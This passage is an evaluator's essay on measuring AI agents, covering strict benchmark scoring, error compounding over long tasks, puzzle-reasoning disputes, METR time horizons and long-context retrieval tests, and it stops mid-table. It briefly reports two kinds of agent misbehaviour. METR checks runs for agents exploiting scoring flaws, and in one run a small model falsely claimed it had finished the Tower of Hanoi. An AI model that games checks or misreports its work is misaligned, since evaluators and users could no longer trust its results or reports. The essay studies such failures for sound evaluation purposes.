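To meet that criterion, the note has to identify five records: the group chat, the travel time in Zainab's calendar, the receipts, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. In one failed run, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of them.

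### Whether the rule is too strict

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes the strictness as deliberate, because a single missing requirement can decide whether the work is ready to use. The dinner task partly supports this. The user asked for the files, and without them someone who doubts the recommendation would have to search the workspace again. But the request was for the "decisive" files. The agent isn't told that the rubric requires five, and a reasonable person might be satisfied with the booking confirmation, the calendar and the receipts.

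Scores are also lower because a typical task has seven or eight criteria, and a run must meet all of them to pass. If an agent met each of eight criteria 94% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would meet all eight in only 0.94⁸, or 61%, of its runs. In practice failures tend to occur together, so this isn't an estimate for any particular model, but it shows how an agent can meet each criterion nearly every time and still fail about 40% of its runs.

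Koc and colleagues rescored 86 of the tasks without the criteria on naming sources and kept the original grades for the other 14. The table gives the new scores for the full benchmark. Its last column gives the share of runs that broke a safety criterion, counting only runs that met all the correctness criteria.

| Model | Passed | Passed without the source criteria | Safety failures in otherwise correct runs |
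|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 68.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 69.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 61.8% | 13.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 59.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 14.2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 50.1% | 12.4% |
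| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 51.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 37.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 31.9% | 7.9% |

Every model's score rises, but the ranking hardly changes. The weaker models gain most, so the strict rule exaggerates how far behind they are. When Koc and colleagues also removed the criteria on outdated information, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, rose to 74.7%, so it still failed about a quarter of its runs under the most lenient scoring. That second change is harder to justify, because an agent that relies on an old web page can send people to a closed restaurant.

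The strict score is reasonable for someone who wants to use the work without checking it, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work is useful. Evaluators who publish it should also report the pass rate for each criterion, and should decide in advance which failures make the work unusable and which the user could fix quickly.

### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

Of the 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness criterion, and 2,589 of those, or 9.9%, failed on safety. In one task, the agent arranges a clinic appointment with the help of a private calendar entry that it must not mention in its reply. An agent can choose a suitable time and still disclose the entry. In a task about freight charges, 40% of all runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

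Some safety failures are less serious than that. In the public part of the benchmark, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires the plan to make sure that someone picks up a child from school. 422 of 531 runs failed it, but a run also fails if its plan doesn't mention the pickup at all. Koc and colleagues found the same problem with six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that part, so these partly measure whether the answer is complete.

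Runs that produce no files also distort the comparison between models, because they fail every criterion, including the ones on safety. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all its runs, but in 15.8% of the runs that produced files. The 9.9% figure doesn't have this problem, because a run without files can't meet the correctness criteria.

The judge model also makes mistakes. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the people agreed with the judge on 250 of the 278 decisions that had a human verdict. On safety, they confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so a single safety failure is weak evidence that an agent did something wrong. The judge's average may be more accurate than its individual verdicts, because it passed 94% of safety criteria overall and the wrong passes among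 them can offset the wrong fails. If the error rates in this small sample held for the whole benchmark, the true safety failure rate would be about 7%, compared with the 6% that the judge reported.

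## Testing reasoning over many steps

The invoice agent makes dozens of tool calls, and a mistake in any of them can leave the spreadsheet wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with a 99.9% rate completes them 90% of the time.

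The same formula gives the length at which success falls to half. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and solving for n gives ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 80% | Length at which it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

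When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks negligible on a one-step test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

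Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions. They correct some of their mistakes, for example by reading an error message and trying again. If an agent errs in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. But an agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it, and the search for invoices from the wrong year returned plausible invoices with no error message. An uncorrected mistake can also mislead the agent in later steps, so the steps aren't independent.

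### Execution without planning

A task with many steps requires planning (deciding what to do and in what order) and execution (carrying out the plan). A failed run doesn't show whether planning or execution went wrong. Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

The model gets a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one or more of these words and adds their values to a running total. In one example, the first turn gives "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The second turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which brings the total to −39. The model never has to recall a fact from its training or decide what to add.

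In the first experiment, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. By the 15th turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

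Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on, either because the context was longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors they made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

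Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear why. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes, or the harness may have helped by removing their earlier reasoning, so that they worked out each turn afresh.

Despite that result, reasoning agents can still be affected by their own mistakes, because a wrong tool call also changes the records that the agent reads later. Sinha and colleagues found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of annotated failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They sorted the failures by hand and acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

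They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered without reasoning managed six at most. The last column of the table applies the pⁿ formula to the counts for four reasoning models.

| Model | Words added in one turn | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
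| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are from 2025 and all four companies have released stronger ones, so the counts are weak evidence about current models, but they show how widely models can differ on a task in which every step is easy. An agent that can run code would add up the numbers with a short program, so the result matters mainly for steps the model has to do itself, such as deciding which of 38 invoices a correction refers to.

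### A few hard steps

Average accuracy can hide the fact that some steps are harder than others. An agent that always gets the first 99 steps of a task right and the hundredth wrong has an average accuracy of 99%. The formula gives it a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing the task, but it fails every time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of squares has n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and an empty square between them. The two colours have to change places. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

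Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a new prompt that contained only the current position. The models therefore had no long context and no record of earlier mistakes. They still made most of their errors at a few positions, where some models were wrong more than half the time. The table gives the success rates of GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort.

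| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Length alone does not determine success, or the rates would fall steadily down each column. With voting, the model solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15 and nearly all with 16.

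Voting means asking for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes. This works if the model is usually right and its mistakes are random. If it gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, extra votes only reinforce that answer. Pushkin and Abbé propose lookahead, which starts when several answers for a move disagree. The model then writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the vote uses those longer answers. Writing out a move's consequences seems to help the model detect a wrong move.

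The hard positions differed between models, so an evaluator can't reuse one model's list for another. Recording accuracy separately for each kind of step is safer.

### Puzzles of increasing size

Pushkin and Abbé took their puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which started a dispute about whether language models can reason. It tested models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles were Checkers Jumping and Blocks World, in which the player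 rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out the whole solution, and a simulator checked every move. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most had up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than those that reasoned first. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). They mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

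Two further results seemed to suggest a deeper problem. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

#### The replies

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the apparent collapse came from the test's design. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. However,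 Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a solution exists if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure.

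In their revised paper, the researchers dropped those puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had failed well before either limit. With eight disks, which take at least 255 moves to solve, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50.

#### Which conclusions survive

The results for the impossible puzzles are worthless, but output limits don't explain the other failures. A list of 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. A model that stops writing to save space may be able to give the rest of the solution, but putting a large disk on a small one at move 40 is a mistake.

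That mistake is probably one of execution. The models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so they knew the method, although they may have remembered a program that appears in many textbooks. But River Crossing takes only 11 moves, which leaves little room for small errors to accumulate, so the early failures there suggest that those models had trouble planning under constraints.

The experiment with the supplied algorithm is less convincing for Checkers Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The pseudocode in the Checkers Jumping prompt tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. Pushkin and Abbé, by contrast, supplied an actual strategy.

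A constant error rate per move could produce the sudden drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, so the drop isn't evidence of a special limit on reasoning. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model got each move right 99.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with six disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that accuracy can fall even more suddenly than this. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A constant, independent error rate didn't fit the results. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up inside the model and cause a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of completing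 a task of length c is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r depends on the model and the prompt. Suppose that this formula and pⁿ both give 50% at 100 steps. At 50 steps, this one gives 94% and pⁿ gives 71%. At 200 steps, they give 16% and 25%. A model could therefore look almost perfect on tasks half as long as the ones it usually fails.

In the Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt gave a simple rule for each move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that the models couldn't copy a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, as the formula predicted. This supports the view that the failures come from execution, though a good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until a new prompt made the model use one fixed method.

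#### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with nine puzzles and six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy still dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, but the models' ranking depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of a logic puzzle that most of the others failed from level three on. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at level six. In a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level four, and no model passed level five.

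Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro also stayed reliable in River Crossing, where the models of early 2025 had mostly failed with three pairs. That makes it hard to see those earlier failures as a fundamental limit. The arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi shows that a model with a small, constant error rate would also show a sudden drop, so sudden drops don't establish that models rely on fragile shortcuts. Utsho and colleagues interpret them that way because they expect true reasoning to get worse gradually.

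### Planning with tools

In these puzzles the model knows all the rules at the start, and nothing unexpected happens. But agents often have to change their plans, as the invoice agent did when it learned that one invoice would arrive late. Yehudai and colleagues report that newer planning benchmarks use everyday problems with constraints that a script can check, and that even the best models struggle with long plans.

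An experiment from August 2026 measures how much an explicit plan helps a tool-using agent. AgentIF-OneDay has 104 everyday tasks. The agent may have to search the web, run code and edit files to produce, for example, a report or a slide deck. Some tasks state the procedure, some require the agent to infer rules from the files, and others require it to revise existing work. A judge model applies 767 scoring points, and unlike in ShellBench, partly correct work earns partial credit.

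*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 on these tasks with and without two additions to the harness. The first makes the model divide the request into up to six subtasks before it starts. The second makes it compare the finished work with the original request and fix any faults.

| Harness | Score (0 to 1) | Tasks with a score of zero | Tool calls per task | Minutes per task |
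|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.771 | 9 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Plan first | 0.804 | 3 | 45.7 | 38.1 |
| Check and repair | 0.804 | 2 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 5 | 51.6 | 53.6 |

Planning first and checking afterwards each raised the score by the same amount, but planning took about 60% more tool calls, while checking added hardly any. The benefit of the check is uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues report a repair rate of only 3.9% with that harness. With 104 tasks, some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

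The experiment doesn't measure how good the plans were. An evaluator could test this by giving the agent a correct plan written by a person. If the agent's score rises a lot, its own planning was limiting its score, but if the score barely changes, the problem is more likely to be in how it carries out the plan.

### Building a test of many steps

An evaluator can build similar tests from the kind of work an agent does. For the invoice agent, a script could invent suppliers with opening balances and a list of instructions, such as "Add $120 to Harlow's balance. If the balance is now above $500, pay off half of it." The model reports the balance after each instruction, and the script calculates the correct balance.

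The script should invent new names and amounts for every run, because a model may have been trained on published puzzles and their solutions. The kinds of instruction should stay the same as the list grows from 10 instructions to 30, 100 and 300, so that only the length changes. Giving the instructions one at a time keeps the test from also measuring whether the model can find its place in a long text.

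The condition about $500 makes the order of the instructions matter. In Sinha and colleagues' single-turn test, a model can add the numbers in any order, so the researchers repeated the test with matrix multiplication, where order matters.

The token limit should be high enough for the model to write the longest correct answer. Even then, the evaluator should count runs that stop early or reach the limit separately from runs that end with a wrong balance, because only a wrong balance is clear evidence of a mistake in the work.

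Checking every step shows where a run went wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct and the 23rd was illegal. The model continued for another 40 moves and then reported that all the disks had reached the target peg, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

For each run, the evaluator can record the first wrong balance, whether later calculations were correct given that balance, and whether the model ever returned to the right figure. Comparing the results with the simple formula also helps. If a model completes 95% of the 10-step lists, the formula predicts that it will complete about 60% of the 100-step lists (0.95¹⁰). A much higher result suggests that the model corrects itself, while a much lower one suggests that errors become more frequent as the run goes on. If the result is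 much lower, the evaluator can replace the earlier balances with correct ones and run the later steps again. If accuracy recovers, the model's earlier mistakes were causing later ones; otherwise, the length of the context or a few hard steps may be responsible.

A second version can test planning. Instead of instructions, the model gets a set of invoices with due dates, a forecast of income and a rule that the bank balance must never fall below $1,000, and must schedule the payments. The script should build the problem around a working schedule, which guarantees that a solution exists, and should accept any schedule that follows the rules. To separate planning from execution, the evaluator can give the model a working schedule in some runs and ask it only to make the payments.

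The checking script also needs testing, with some solutions known to be right and others that each break one rule. The checker that Utsho and colleagues published for Checkers Jumping checks that a piece jumps over another piece, but not that the other piece is the opposite colour, so it would accept illegal solutions.

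## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it, because an evaluator cannot count the steps in repairing a program the way they can count the moves in a puzzle. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method.

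### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the agent. These people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. When METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.

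The tasks vary widely in how long they take people. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

Next, the agent attempts each task several times. The original study used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A script scores each run. If the score is a number, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

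METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's results.

If h is four hours and β is 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than h, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2, or −1.2, and p is 77%. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

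The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The logistic curve is convenient, but it isn't based on a theory of how models fail. The pⁿ formula for many-step tasks suggests a different curve, in which the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The table compares the two curves for a horizon of four hours.

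| Human time | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both curves to a collection of mathematical problems. The two curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of curve matters more for predictions far from the 50% point, such as the chance that this agent completes a 16-hour task.

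Because the curve has only two parameters, it can also give odd results. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall even as the model improves on hard tasks. Suppose the model above gets better at long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rises to eight hours and the slope flattens to 0.4. Its 80% horizon then drops from 48 minutes to 43, even if it does no worse on any short task.

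### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

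Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's wider data. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If a task's length were all that mattered and the runs were independent, they would have expected about 60%. Some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length, so an evaluator learns more from adding tasks than runs.

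METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Giving the invoice agent a mailbox ten times as large wouldn't make its task ten times as long either, because ten people could each read a tenth of the messages. Debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem would count as a long task.

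### From two seconds to twelve hours

The original suite had 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that take them one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

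Part of the improvement came from models correcting their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 runs, while o1 did so in only two of its 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but most of the change in the results came from the new tasks and chance.

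| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4–16) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% without any change to the model. The older models' horizons mostly fell or rose less, so growth since 2023 also looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so its later figures may differ from these.

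By then the suite was becoming too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the figure literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

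Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. When a model passes nearly everything, a few long tasks largely determine the result. *How to game the METR plot* made this objection to the original suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Suppose that a model passes seven of 14 tasks of similar length, that these tasks alone determine its horizon, and that the slope stays at 0.6. One more success would raise the horizon by about 39%, and two more would nearly double it. The other tasks in the suite reduce this effect, but it is still large.

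According to the same critique, many of those 14 tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, and developers were already training models for that kind of work. A longer horizon could therefore reflect targeted training rather than a general improvement.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

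The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

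These results are a reason not to use a horizon from coding tasks to predict how well a model will choose a research question. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can check the answers, but judgment is harder to train when nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

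Measurement is also becoming more difficult. Experts have to grade such tasks, which is slower than running a script, and they may disagree. Even when a script can grade a long task, timing people on it is slow. Four attempts at a 30-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, and some would fail. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times. Testing a model takes one to two weeks, partly because METR's staff check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

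A time horizon can't be converted directly into a gain in research speed. That would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for models and checking their work, according to METR's note on limitations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence instead, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

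### How errors in the human times affect the result

The original study used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts alone, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in three hours and two others give up after six, the recorded time is three hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include failed human attempts and account for other uncertainty in the human times. Including the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

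The doubling time is steadier because many errors affect all models alike. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizons of the best models would be underestimated.

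The choice of people to time matters even more. METR had contractors and the regular maintainers of its own software work on the same small set of problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, largely because they didn't know the code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held generally, a model with a four-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a maintainer only 13 to 48 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of the horizon as the time a new employee or freelancer would need, rather than someone who already knows the project.

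I would trust the trend more than any single horizon. A company can't learn from METR's chart whether a model can replace four hours of an experienced employee's work, even if the interval is narrow.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and let the relation between difficulty and human time follow a flexible curve.

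Nguyen and Fithian's curve of task difficulty against task length was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Elsewhere the curve was close to METR's straight line. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. On all 12 of their measures, the curve also predicted tasks left out of the fitting better on average than METR's line did.

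This mainly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they calculated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's chart. METR's figures may therefore measure ability on software tasks well even where the conversion into minutes is wrong.

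The concern for current models is with longer tasks. Tasks that take people a week may be only slightly harder for a model than tasks that take two days, or they may be much harder. METR's straight line would hide either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have success criteria that a script can check. Ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. A model could therefore do well on METR's tasks and still be of limited use in ordinary work.

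Kwa and colleagues anticipated this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks, and they found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

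METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The difference may come partly from the time estimates, which were for people who already knew the code and may have understated how long the easier problems take. METR later found that horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but their lengths were very different.

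METR accepts much of the criticism. It reports that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on a script, and it says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day. It argues that the trend still holds on messier tasks, which is a reasonable defence, but the tasks it tested were only moderately messy. A test that a script can grade leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

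### Applying the method to other work

An evaluator can use the same method for bookkeeping or customer service, but should first check that the time a task takes a human predicts whether the agent succeeds. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relation between the two for questions about videos. A time horizon means little in such cases, because a model may fail one-minute tasks as often as one-hour tasks.

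For the invoice agent, the evaluator could time several bookkeepers on tasks that range from finding one invoice to reconciling a year of accounts. The bookkeepers should know the client's records about as well as the agent will, since someone who has handled the account for years may finish much faster. The evaluator should record both failed and successful attempts, and include enough tasks that are usually too hard for the agent. If the agent passes nearly all the tasks, it is more honest to report "longer than eight hours" than a precise figure from the far end of the curve.

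## Testing retrieval and reasoning in a long input

The invoice agent can enter the $540 invoice by mistake even though the supplier's correction is in its context. Evaluators study this kind of failure by giving a model a long text all at once and asking a question about it. (In LOCA-bench, the context fills up as the agent works.) The simplest version of this test is now too easy for leading models, but they still fail many harder versions.

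### Needles in a haystack

The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a fact, the needle, in a long and mostly unrelated text, the haystack. Greg Kamradt, who published a popular version in 2023, used essays by Paul Graham as the haystack. The needle might be "The spare key to the Harlow warehouse is in the blue tin." The evaluator puts this sentence at the start of the text, then a tenth of the way through, and so on to the end, and repeats this with texts of other lengths. Each time, the model has to say where the spare key is. The results form a grid showing the model's accuracy for each text length and needle position.

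In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) added invented facts to novels by Honoré de Balzac, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They tested a grid of ten input lengths and ten depths at which the facts were placed. Some questions required finding a stated fact, and others required drawing a conclusion from the facts.

| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts, average over all lengths | Stated facts, longest input | Conclusions, longest input |
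|---|---|---|---|---|
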